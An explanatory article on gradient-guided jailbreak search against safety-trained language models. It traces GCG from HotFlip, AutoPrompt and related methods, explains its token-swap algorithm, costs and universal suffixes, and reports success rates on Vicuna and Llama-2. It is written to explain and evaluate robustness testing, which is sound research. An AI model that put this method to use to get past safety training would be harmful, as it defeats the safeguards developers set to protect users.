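# Gradient-guided token replacement (GCG) and edit-based prompt search (FLRT) as jailbreak attacks on aligned language models

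## Background: jailbreaks, token search and the methods before 2023

Automated jailbreaking uses a search algorithm to find text that makes a safety-trained language model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The best-known algorithm, the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack (GCG), appeared in July 2023. It starts from a string of fixed length and replaces one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Later methods such as FLRT, from July 2024, also insert and delete tokens, so the string's length can change during the search. Both GCG and FLRT descend from earlier work on attacking programs that classify news articles or film reviews, and on searching for better prompts for ordinary tasks.

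Researchers study these attacks largely to test defences. A model that withstands a weak search may still fail against a stronger one, so the strength of a robustness claim depends on the strength of the search used to test it.

### Aligned models, chat templates and jailbreaks

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has about 50,000 of them. Common words tend to be single tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces, not always where a reader would expect. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, describe a search that produced the tokens "jui" and "cy". Together they spell "juicy", but the model's software splits that word into "juic" and "y". A search over tokens can therefore end on a sequence that no typed text reproduces, though Guo and colleagues found this for only about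 2% of tokens.

The model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

Developers train a raw model further on written instructions and human ratings so that it follows requests but refuses those they deem harmful. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, uses "aligned" to mean trained not to produce harmful content, though "alignment" also has much broader meanings in AI research.

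A chatbot's user types only part of what the model reads. The application wraps the message in a chat template, which often begins with a system message from the developer. A marker then opens the user's turn, the user's text follows, and another marker opens the assistant's turn, where the model begins to write. An attacker controls only the user's text. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, stress that this makes the attack much harder. Earlier work had let the attacker choose the tokens immediately before the model's answer, but in a chat the template's tokens come between the attacker's text and the answer.

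Suppose a developer trains a model to treat pancake recipes as forbidden. When a user asks how to make pancakes, the model apologises and declines. A jailbreak is any input that gets the model to give the recipe anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, usually with a cover story about who was asking and why. An automated attack can leave the request unchanged and append an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that is found by search and need not mean anything.

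### How researchers describe and measure an attack

An attack depends first on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and internal computations, which anyone can get by downloading an open model. A black-box attacker can only send text and see what the model returns.

An attack can also work on requests or models other than those it was built on. A suffix is universal if it is found by searching on several requests together and also works on new ones. An attack transfers if a suffix found on one model, such as a downloaded one, also works on another, such as a chatbot whose weights are secret. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) tested transfer with 100 short prompts they had found on GPT-2. For half of them, the much larger GPT-3 began its answer with the same token as GPT-2.

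Attacks are usually scored by attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack worked. If 37 of 100 recipe requests yield a recipe, the ASR is 37%. The rule, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as a recipe is called the judge. Judges can be badly wrong. For example, a rule that looks for the opening word "Sure" would count "Sure, I'd love to help, but I can't give you a pancake recipe" as a success. Carlini and colleagues used a judge that only checked whether the answer contained a rude word, and they found a reply that used the word and then took it back as a joke.

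Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 60 corresponds to the same average uncertainty as a choice among 60 equally likely next tokens. "The cat sat on the mat" has a low perplexity, and the same words shuffled have a high one. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a perplexity under GPT-2 of about 63 for ordinary news articles and 331 after an older attack had replaced words with supposed synonyms. A simple perplexity filter can therefore detect attacks that produce gibberish.

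The amount of compute an attack uses also matters. A forward pass is one run of the model over a text, and computing gradients requires an additional backward pass. A FLOPs budget, which caps the total number of arithmetic operations, is the fairest way to compare two attacks, because a pass through a large model takes far more operations than a pass through a small one.

### Why text is hard to optimise

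A search needs a number to push down. "Does the model give the recipe?" is a poor choice, since it requires generating a whole answer at each try and returns only yes or no. The usual substitute is the probability of a chosen opening, such as "Sure, here is how to make pancakes". If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of that opening, the token-forcing loss is

L(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})].

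One forward pass gives all the terms of the loss. The loss is about 4.6 when the model assigns the whole opening a probability of 1%, and about 0.7 at 50%. Jones and colleagues note that greedy decoding is certain to produce the opening when its probability is above 50%. The opening's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can exceed one half only if each of them does, and a token with more than half the probability is always the top choice.

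Carlini and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to continue with unwanted content unaided once they had begun with it, so an attack can target only the opening of the response. The loss does not measure what follows that opening.

Lowering such a loss is routine with an image because pixels are numbers. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to all the pixels lowers the loss, and the attacker takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't change "butter" slightly and can only replace it with another token.

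Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker with white-box access can change those numbers freely. The result is a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that correspond to no text and so can't be typed into a chat window. A hard prompt consists of real tokens. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that rounding a good soft prompt to the nearest real tokens makes it much less effective.

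An attacker cannot try every suffix, because 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁹⁴ of them. Even the suffixes that are one swap away from the current one, meaning one token is replaced by another at the same position, number about a million, and checking each exactly takes a forward pass.

The way around this is to use the gradient only to estimate how a token swap would change the loss. Let e be the embedding of the current token at some position, g the gradient of the loss with respect to e, and e′ the embedding of a possible replacement. The estimated change in loss is (e′ − e) · g. For example, if embeddings have just two numbers, the current token is at (1, 1) and the gradient is (2, −1), then a candidate at (0, 2) differs from the current token by (−1, 1). The estimate is −3, so the loss is predicted to fall. A candidate at (2, 1) gives +2, a predicted rise. A single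 backward pass and a little multiplication give this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is accurate only for very small changes to the embedding, and a swap makes a large one, so the true change in loss may have a different size or even the opposite sign.

### Gradient-guided replacement

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the estimate to text attacks. Its target was a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. HotFlip uses one backward pass to estimate how much each single-character change would raise the classifier's error. It then combines changes using beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of changes at once. Changing one letter, "mood" to "mooP", moved an article about Soweto from World, at 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, at 95%. With beam search, the attack fooled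 the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when only errors made with at least 90% confidence were counted.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea from single inputs to whole datasets, searching for a short string that would mislead a model when placed in front of any text in a dataset. The search starts from a filler word repeated a few times. It averages the gradient over a batch of examples and uses it to shortlist replacements for each position by a linear estimate of their effect on the loss. A beam search then works from left to right, scoring the shortlisted tokens on the actual loss. Three irrelevant words in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

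Wallace and colleagues had to fix the trigger's length in advance. A one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%. Their triggers also transferred between models. Single words found using two logical inference models reduced the accuracy of a third, which was not used in the search, from about 91% to roughly 1% or less on one class of examples.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used token search to study models rather than attack them. It tested what a masked language model, one trained to fill in blanks, has learned before it is trained for a specific task. The researchers gave the model a film review, a few adjustable tokens and a blank, and searched for tokens that made the word in the blank show whether the review was favourable. At each step the algorithm takes one position, shortlists the k tokens with the best gradient estimates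 (k was between 10 and 100 in the sentiment experiments), runs the model on each, and keeps the best. The search judged prompts only by their score, and the winning prompt for one model, RoBERTa, was the near-gibberish "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it the model classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible prompt written by hand.

Jones and colleagues' algorithm, ARCA, keeps AutoPrompt's design of shortlisting candidate tokens and then checking them, but changes how it estimates which tokens to shortlist. ARCA can search over the prompt and the model's output together, one token at a time. For each position, it averages gradients taken at several random tokens, while AutoPrompt uses only the gradient at the current token. The averaging is meant to offset the weakness of a single gradient as an estimate for tokens far from the one where it was taken.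 ARCA also computes the parts of the objective available from a single forward pass exactly, rather than estimating them. Jones and colleagues compared the methods by searching for short prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a given US senator. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%.

A second group of methods chooses tokens only at the end of the search. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), whose toolkit *TROPT* gathers these optimisers behind one interface, class such methods as continuous relaxations, separate from the gradient-based line from HotFlip to GCG. Guo and colleagues' method, GBDA, searches over a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary, where each row encodes a probability for every token. The model receives blends of embeddings drawn according to those probabilities, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the table. At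 the end, the attacker samples real strings from the table and tests them. GBDA cut a news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, but its success rate never exceeded 5% on Jones and colleagues' task of making a model write a senator's name. Changing an existing article enough to get it misclassified is evidently much easier than making a model write a particular name.

PEZ, a method by Wen and colleagues, keeps a continuous vector for each prompt position. At every step it rounds the vectors to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the unrounded vectors. Small updates can therefore add up until a vector's nearest token changes. Wen and colleagues used PEZ mainly to recover prompts from images. Their eight-token prompt for a photograph of a camp at night included "milkyway" and "campfire". Longer prompts always fitted the training objective better,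 but prompts of about 16 tokens produced the best images because longer ones overfitted.

### Rewriting by insertion and deletion

All of these methods except HotFlip keep the length of the text fixed during a run. In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues treat insertions and deletions as chains of character flips. To turn "past" into "pas!t", the fourth character flips from "t" to "!" and the empty slot after it flips to "t". The estimated effect of an insertion is the sum of the estimates for its flips, scaled down for the length of the chain. Deletion works the same way, with the later letters moving left.

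When the attack could flip, insert or delete characters, about 80% of its edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one. Ebrahimi and colleagues used only flips when they trained classifiers to resist the attack, because insertions and deletions took many times longer to generate. An insertion or deletion in their attack shifts the characters after it only up to the end of the word. A prompt made of tokens has no such boundary, so an insertion near the front shifts every token after it.

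The attack by Li and colleagues, CLARE, needs no gradients and so no chains. It works on a black-box classifier with three moves, each of which places a blank in the text and has a masked language model fill it:

- Replace blanks out one word, as when "fantastic" becomes "amazing".
- Insert adds a blank between two words, so that "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend".
- Merge covers two neighbouring words with one blank. If the filler is one of the two ("New York" becoming "York"), the effect is a deletion.

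CLARE scores the best move at each position by how far it lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer, then applies the moves in order of score until the classifier errs. Li and colleagues also tested each type of move separately on 1,000 news articles. Replacement succeeded on 66.7%, insertion on 68.1% and merging on 47.2%. Using all three together succeeded on 79.1% and changed fewer words.

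That is the most direct early evidence that extra kinds of edit help a text attack, but part of the gain may come from scoring more candidates, since three moves give the search up to three times as many options at each position. CLARE also had to keep the text fluent and close to the original, which makes an extra way of rephrasing more useful than it would be in a search that allows gibberish.

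Edit-based search was also used to improve prompts. *GrIPS*, by Prasad, Hase and colleagues (2022), edits an instruction written for people to try to improve a model's performance. It splits the instruction into phrases and applies random edits that delete a phrase, paraphrase one, exchange two, or add back one that an earlier step deleted. Prasad and colleagues call the exchange a swap, but it is a different operation from replacing a token. Each round produces five candidates, scores them on 100 labelled examples and keeps the best if it beats the current instruction. With the default limit of ten rounds, the search uses at most 5,000 model evaluations.

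Across eight classification tasks, accuracy rose by 2.36 to 9.36 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the deletion edit lowered accuracy the most, by 2.56 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.3 points for each of the other edits. Some of the improved instructions make no sense. For example, the search shortened an instruction for sorting tweets into positive and negative to "In this task, you are given a text from tweets . There." and it still outperformed the original.

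By early 2023, inserting and deleting were familiar operations, but of the methods here only HotFlip had combined them with gradients, and only to edit the characters in a classifier's input. Guo and colleagues called the restriction to replacements a clear limitation of GBDA, which does not extend easily to insertions and deletions. Jones and colleagues listed adaptive prompt lengths among the improvements still to make. Neither group suggested that a fixed length made attacks fail, though Guo and colleagues worried that the resulting text might read less naturally.

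### The view in mid-2023

In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried the best of these tools on chat models. They used ARCA and GBDA to choose up to 30 tokens of the user's text in otherwise harmless conversations, and counted an attack as successful if the model produced a chosen rude word or phrase of one to three tokens. The adversarial tokens came either before the user's question ("distant") or after it ("nearby"). Of the three models tested, only Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA, had training meant to prevent such output.

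| Model | ARCA, distant | ARCA, nearby | GBDA, distant | GBDA, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Carlini and colleagues thought the bottom row could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were too weak to tell. To separate these explanations, they tested the attacks on puzzles with known solutions. For example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the likely next token is a closing bracket. By trying up to a million short openings for each of many such phrases, the team collected rare outputs for which they already had a working prompt. They then tested whether each attack could find a prompt that produced one of these outputs, using between 2 and 20 tokens.

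ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA solved 3.1%. When allowed ten times as many tokens as the known solution, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Both methods usually failed to find solutions that were known to exist, even though the model was much easier to attack than Vicuna.

The puzzles prove that the attacks were weak, but they involve getting GPT-2 to produce odd next words, with no refusal to overcome, so they can't show that a working text existed for Vicuna. For evidence about chat models, Carlini and colleagues turned to images. Some chat models accept images, which reach the language model as continuous vectors, and plain gradient descent on the images made every model they tested produce the chosen output 100% of the time. So some vectors do defeat the training. Whether real tokens could produce any of these vectors remained open, and Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that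 a better text search would succeed.

The next month, Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published GCG. It differs from AutoPrompt mainly by considering token swaps at every position in each step.

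## July 2023: how the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack works

GCG starts from a filler suffix, usually 20 exclamation marks, and changes one token at each step to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Zou and colleagues describe the attack as a careful combination of three elements that already existed in similar forms: a target opening, a gradient-guided search, and optimisation over several requests and models at once.

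### The target opening

GCG changes the suffix's tokens to lower the token-forcing loss L, the negative log probability of the target opening. The request and the chat template stay fixed. For the pancake request, the target is "Sure, here is how to make pancakes", which agrees to the request and repeats it.

Zou and colleagues avoided both longer and shorter targets. Maximising the probability of a longer target, such as a whole pancake recipe, would tie the search to one particular wording for no benefit, because many recipes would do and the model may well be more likely to produce a different one. A full recipe also answers only one request, which makes it useless for finding a universal suffix.

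The attacker could instead target only the first token, "Sure", which was often enough in the earlier attacks that used images. In text, the search may then find a suffix that makes "Sure" more likely by replacing the request, such as one meaning "Never mind, tell me a joke". Repeating the request in the target mostly prevents this, because a model that is about to tell a joke is unlikely to begin with "here is how to make pancakes".

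Attackers hope that a model that has begun this way will go on to give the recipe, but it may not. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a GCG run against Google's Gemma 1.1 7B in which the suffix gave the target opening a probability above 60%, a loss of about 0.5 or less, which is close to the best the search could achieve. The model produced the opening and then completed the answer harmlessly. Geisler and colleagues also object that attackers usually write one opening by hand and use it against every model, even though models differ in how they naturally phrase agreement.

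### A gradient for every token in the vocabulary

GCG chooses replacements using HotFlip's linear estimate of the change in loss, (e′ − e) · g, where e and e′ are the embeddings of the current and candidate tokens and g is the gradient of the loss at e. It gets this estimate for the whole vocabulary at once by taking the gradient with respect to the current token's one-hot vector.

A one-hot vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token in use is 1 and all the others are 0. A model normally finds a token's embedding by looking up a row in a large table, and a lookup has no derivative. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain the way around this: multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives exactly the same row, and a multiplication does have a derivative. If W is the table and W_v is the embedding of token v, the chain rule gives

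∂L/∂(one-hot entry v) = g · W_v.

The result is a list with one number for each token that could go in that position.

In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the gradient was (2, −1) and the current token was at (1, 1). The candidate at (0, 2) gets the entry −2, the candidate at (2, 1) gets +3, and the current token gets +1. Subtracting the current token's entry from the other two gives −3 and +2, the same estimated changes as before. GCG leaves out this subtraction because it shifts every candidate at a position by the same amount and so cannot change their order. The subtraction would matter if GCG used gradients to compare swaps at different positions, but GCG compares those only by their exact losses.

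### One step of the search

Zou and colleagues start from an ideal that nobody can afford, called greedy coordinate descent. It would try every possible single-token swap, measure the loss of each, and make the best one. It is "greedy" because it takes the best immediate improvement without planning ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. GCG approximates it in five operations:

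1. Run the model on the current input followed by the target, then run one backward pass. This gives the one-hot gradient at every position of the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries. These are the tokens that the linear estimate favours.
3. Build a batch of B candidates. For each one, copy the current suffix, pick a position at random, pick a token at random from that position's shortlist, and make the swap.
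4. Run the model on each candidate and compute its exact loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

In their experiments Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps.

GCG therefore uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test, not which one to make. The first two operations require white-box access, but the rest require only measuring the loss. An attacker can therefore filter candidates with a different model and send only the remaining ones to the model under attack. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) built an attack on this separation in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*.

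AutoPrompt makes the same division but uses each step's whole batch on one position chosen in advance. GCG spreads the batch over all the positions and keeps the best replacement found at any of them, so with these settings it tries about 26 tokens at each. Zou and colleagues call the change seemingly minor and its effect surprisingly large. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG got Vicuna to produce 88% of a set of exact target strings, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

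One likely reason is that, at any given step, replacing a token can lower the loss more at some positions than at others. If AutoPrompt picks a position where the current token is already about as good as any, it wastes the step. Hayase and colleagues' variant of GCG exploits these differences by trying one replacement at every position, then trying more tokens only at the position where the loss fell most. It needed about half as many queries as ordinary GCG. So concentrating on one position can work well, provided the search has some evidence about which position to choose.

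The settings may also have put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage. Zou and colleagues gave both methods k = 256 and B = 512, but a single position has only 256 shortlisted tokens. If their version of AutoPrompt drew its batch from that shortlist, at least half of its 512 evaluations were repeats. Part of the gap between the two methods would then come from these repeats rather than from the choice of position.

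### What a run costs

Suppose the model has 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the attacker wants the pancake recipe. With a 20-token suffix, each step narrows the options as follows:

| | Calculation | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Possible single-token swaps | 20 × 32,000 | about 640,000 |
| Shortlisted by gradient | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
| Evaluated exactly | B | 512 |

At each step, GCG measures fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps, and only a tenth of the shortlisted ones. The best swap on the shortlist therefore has roughly a one in ten chance of being in the batch, but the chance that the batch includes at least one of the 51 best, the top 1% of the shortlist, is better than 99%. Random sampling works reasonably well because the search can make progress with good swaps even if they aren't the best ones.

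Over 500 steps, the search evaluates 512 × 500 = 256,000 candidates, each with its own forward pass. A common rule of thumb puts a forward pass at two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. If the model reads 100 tokens each time, counting the template, request, suffix and target, the cost is:

- One forward pass: 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs
- The whole run: 256,000 × 1.4 × 10¹² ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

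Computing the gradients adds very little compute. Each step needs one extra forward pass and one backward pass, and a backward pass takes at most about twice as much compute as a forward pass. The total is therefore equivalent to at most about three forward passes per step, or 1,500 over the run, which is 0.6% of the 256,000 used to check candidates.

The total depends on the implementation. The text before the suffix, including the request, is the same for every candidate, so a program can process it once and reuse the result. *nanoGCG*, a later software package from the AI security company Gray Swan AI, does this by default. GCG also repeats some evaluations because it keeps no record of the suffixes it has already tried. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024; a different group from the one behind CLARE) added such a record to a smaller version of the search, with 64 candidates per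 step for 100 steps, and found that 5.9% of evaluations were repeats.

### How good the linear estimate is

The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists two assumptions behind using gradients to score changes. The first is that the rest of the input stays fixed while the attack considers a change. GCG meets this assumption because each candidate differs from the current suffix by a single token. The second is that the loss is close to linear around the current input. This often fails because token swaps make large jumps away from that input.

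Distance also distorts the ranking. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on both how well a swap lines up with the downhill direction and how far it moves the embedding. In the earlier example, with the current token at (1, 1) and a gradient of (2, −1), a candidate at (0.8, 1.1) lies exactly downhill but very close, and its estimated change in loss is −0.5. A candidate at (1, 6) lies more than 60 degrees away from the downhill direction, but it is so far off that its estimate is −5. GCG ranks the distant candidate first, although a linear estimate is least reliable over long distances.

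Li and colleagues measured how well the predicted order of tokens matches the true one. They ran GCG with a suffix of just one token and a shortlist of 64, for 100 steps. Every tenth step, they ranked the 64 shortlisted tokens by gradient and again by the loss each actually produced, which gave 640 pairs of ranks. Their measure of agreement, the concordance correlation coefficient, is

ρ = 2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²),

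where μₓ and μᵧ are the means of the two sets of ranks, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, and σₓᵧ is their covariance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete reversal. Here both sets are rankings of the same 64 tokens, so their means and variances are equal and the formula reduces to an ordinary rank correlation.

The agreement was 0.044, so the order within the shortlist was almost worthless. It rose to 0.285 when Li and colleagues penalised tokens far from the current one. This supports the idea that distance causes much of the error, though the corrected ranking is still poor.

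The experiment compares only tokens already on the shortlist, so it doesn't show whether the shortlist is better than a random selection from the vocabulary. Cardoso and colleagues have some evidence on that. They use GCG for a harmless purpose, finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a small model, Gemma 2 2B. For 50 such features, they tried new token swaps in prompts from earlier runs and recorded which swaps helped and where the gradient had ranked them.

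Among swaps drawn from the gradient's 1,024 top-ranked tokens, helpful ones were spread almost evenly across the ranks. The highest ranks still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because the occasional very good swap tended to be there. When the team drew tokens from the entire vocabulary, better-ranked tokens were more likely to help. But the gradient consistently ranked some helpful tokens very low, most of them punctuation and formatting.

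These results come from a different objective, so the details may not carry over to the token-forcing loss. Together with Li and colleagues' figure, they suggest that the gradient is fairly useful for discarding bad tokens but poor at ordering the rest. Li and colleagues criticise GCG for sampling uniformly from its shortlist, which ignores the gradient's ranking of those tokens. With a correlation of 0.044, ignoring the ranking loses little on average, but uniform sampling does miss some of the rare large improvements near the top of the ranking.

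A rough gradient may be all that GCG needs. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replaced the true gradient with a prediction. They fitted a linear formula that guesses the gradient from the model's internal state during a forward pass, and left the rest of GCG unchanged. On a standard set of 320 test requests, the two versions had these success rates:

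| Model | True gradient | Predicted gradient | Random suffix, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 5.9% |

The differences between the true and predicted gradients are within the margin of error. The runs used only 25 steps and a shortlist of 64, so a better gradient might still help in a longer search. Ciosek and colleagues also report that their version processed requests 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Dropping the backward pass can't save that much arithmetic when each step evaluates 512 candidates. Their batches may have been much smaller, or the running time may have depended mostly on something other than the number of operations.

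Hayase and colleagues call the gradient "a rather weak signal," which they say is why GCG combines it with greedy search. They also built a version that doesn't use the gradient. Testing hundreds of candidates on the actual loss accounts for most of GCG's effectiveness and nearly all of its computation.

### One suffix for many requests

So far the search has produced a suffix for one request. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues run the same loop on several requests at once. Suppose the developer has forbidden recipes for pancakes, waffles and omelettes. Each request gets its own target ("Sure, here is how to make waffles" and so on), but all three share a single suffix. For m requests, the search minimises the sum

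L₁(suffix) + L₂(suffix) + … + L_m(suffix).

This changes two of the operations. To build the shortlists, the algorithm adds up the gradients from all the requests after clipping each to unit norm (a length of 1). Without clipping, a request whose gradient was ten times as long as the others would largely determine the shortlists. To choose among the candidates, the algorithm adds up their exact losses. It doesn't rescale these, so a request with a high loss can still dominate the final choice.

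The algorithm also adds the requests one at a time. It starts with pancakes, adds waffles once the suffix works for pancakes, and adds omelettes only once it works for both, continuing from the same suffix each time. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for every request from the start. A plausible explanation is that the early search is easier, and that a suffix that already works on one request is a better starting point for the next than a row of exclamation marks.

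The same method extends to several models by adding up their losses and gradients. Models of different sizes may use embeddings of different lengths, in which case their embedding gradients can't be meaningfully added. But their one-hot gradients have one entry per vocabulary token, so they can be added directly if the models share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Zou and colleagues combined 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna this way.

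Finding a universal suffix takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs a forward pass for every active request. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests, so with all of them active, each step of 512 candidates takes 25 × 512 = 12,800 forward passes. A run of 500 steps would take 6.4 million if every request were active throughout, but adding the requests gradually reduces that number.

### Steps that make the loss worse

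At each step, GCG replaces its current suffix with the lowest-loss candidate in the batch, even if that candidate is worse than the current suffix. If the current loss is 1.20 and the best of the 512 candidates has a loss of 1.27, GCG still switches to that candidate. The method is therefore not a strict descent, although its name and motivation suggest one. GrIPS, the earlier search over edited instructions, accepts only improvements.

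Accepting a worse suffix can help the search. If no swap on the shortlist improves the current suffix, a search that accepted only improvements would stay where it was, compute the same gradient and shortlists at each step, and keep failing. GCG instead takes the least bad swap, which changes the gradient and makes new swaps available. However, it can also move away from a good suffix and never return to it.

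The last suffix in a run is therefore not always the best. NanoGCG records the loss at every step and returns the suffix with the lowest loss. Hayase and colleagues' attack keeps a buffer of the best strings found so far and always works from the best one. A new string replaces the worst one in the buffer only if its loss is no higher. Gray Swan AI includes an optional buffer in nanoGCG but turns it off by default to match the original algorithm.

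Because the batches are random, two runs from the same starting point can also produce quite different results. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts, on 50 features chosen to be mostly difficult. The median gap between the best and worst of the three results was 20% of the strongest activation that ordinary text produced. Starting from fluent text that the model had generated led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that no working suffix exists.

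### Suffixes that change when typed

When a suffix found by GCG is typed as text, the tokenizer may split it into different tokens from the ones the search chose, and the number of tokens may change too. Guo and colleagues' search had the same problem when it produced "jui" and "cy".

Suppose a vocabulary contains "pan", "cake" and "pancake", and a 20-token suffix has "pan" in its seventh position. If GCG swaps "cake" into the eighth, it measures the loss for that exact list of 20 tokens. But when someone types the suffix as text, the tokenizer reads "pancake" as one token. The model then receives a 19-token suffix, with every later token moved one place to the left, so the loss that GCG measured was for a different input.

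NanoGCG deals with this by converting each candidate to text, tokenizing the text again, and keeping the candidate only if the tokens are unchanged. This filter is on by default, but it isn't part of the algorithm Zou and colleagues described, which works purely on tokens. Another common restriction limits the search to tokens made of ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and basic symbols). Both restrictions reduce the number of available swaps, so the 640,000 in the example is an upper limit. If the program filters a batch after drawing it, a step also evaluates fewer than 512 candidates.

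When Li and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1, they had to replace the usual starting suffix, a row of exclamation marks, because the model's tokenizer did not split it into the intended 20 tokens.

The filter also keeps the suffix's length fixed. A swap could change the length only if the new text tokenizes differently. Putting "cake" after "pan" would merge two tokens into one, and a swap that made the tokenizer split a word differently could add a token. The filter rejects both, so a suffix that starts with 20 tokens still has 20 at the end of the run.

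## What GCG achieved in 2023 and where it fell short

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, a benchmark they built from 500 harmful strings, each 3 to 44 tokens long, and 500 harmful requests. The attack succeeds on a string only if the model outputs it exactly, but it succeeds on a request if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply, so a judge has to assess those answers.

### Results on open models

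The main experiments ran a separate search for each of the first 100 strings and the first 100 requests. Each search optimized 20 tokens over 500 steps. Those tokens were the attacker's whole message when the goal was to make the model output a string, and came after the request when the goal was compliance. To test universal suffixes, Zou and colleagues ran one search on 25 requests and then tried the resulting suffix on 100 others.

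"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA. AutoPrompt used the same settings as GCG, while PEZ and GBDA ran 16 searches at once for each item and kept the best result. The attacks targeted Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta chat model that is much harder to jailbreak. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | Single requests | Universal suffix, 25 training requests | Universal suffix, 100 new requests |
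|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether Vicuna was robust or the available attacks were too weak. These results showed that the attacks had been too weak, because real tokens got Vicuna to comply with nearly every request. But AutoPrompt also succeeded on 95% of the same requests when given the same target openings, so on Vicuna the choice of target probably mattered at least as much as GCG's new search.

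The exact-string results are the best evidence that GCG is the stronger search, because scoring them requires no judge and the gap is large on both models. On single requests to Llama-2, GCG leads AutoPrompt by only 11 points, which could be chance with 100 requests.

### Why the universal suffix did better

On Llama-2, a single suffix worked on 84% of requests not used in the search, while suffixes each made for one request worked only 56% of the time. This is surprising because it is easier to find a suffix that only has to work on one request.

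One explanation is that a search on a single request can take shortcuts. Thompson and Sklar (2024), who introduced the edit-based attack FLRT, found that their searches often placed part of the target opening in the prompt. A suffix that contains most of "Sure, here is how to make pancakes" makes the model more likely to repeat those words, which lowers the loss, but the model may still refuse in the next sentence. A universal suffix has no room for 25 different openings, so the search has to find text that works across requests. Zou and colleagues noticed that suffixes found on several requests and models tended to contain more recognisable phrases, which fits this explanation.

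The universal search also had up to 25 times as much compute as a search on one request, and it tried each new request with a suffix that already worked on others.

Chance may also explain part of the difference. The 56% comes from 100 separate searches, some of which presumably got stuck, while the 84% comes from one suffix found in a single search. A second search might have found a much better or worse one. Training on many requests doesn't always produce a stronger attack. AutoPrompt's universal suffix for Llama-2 worked on 35% of new requests, compared with 45% for its single-request suffixes.

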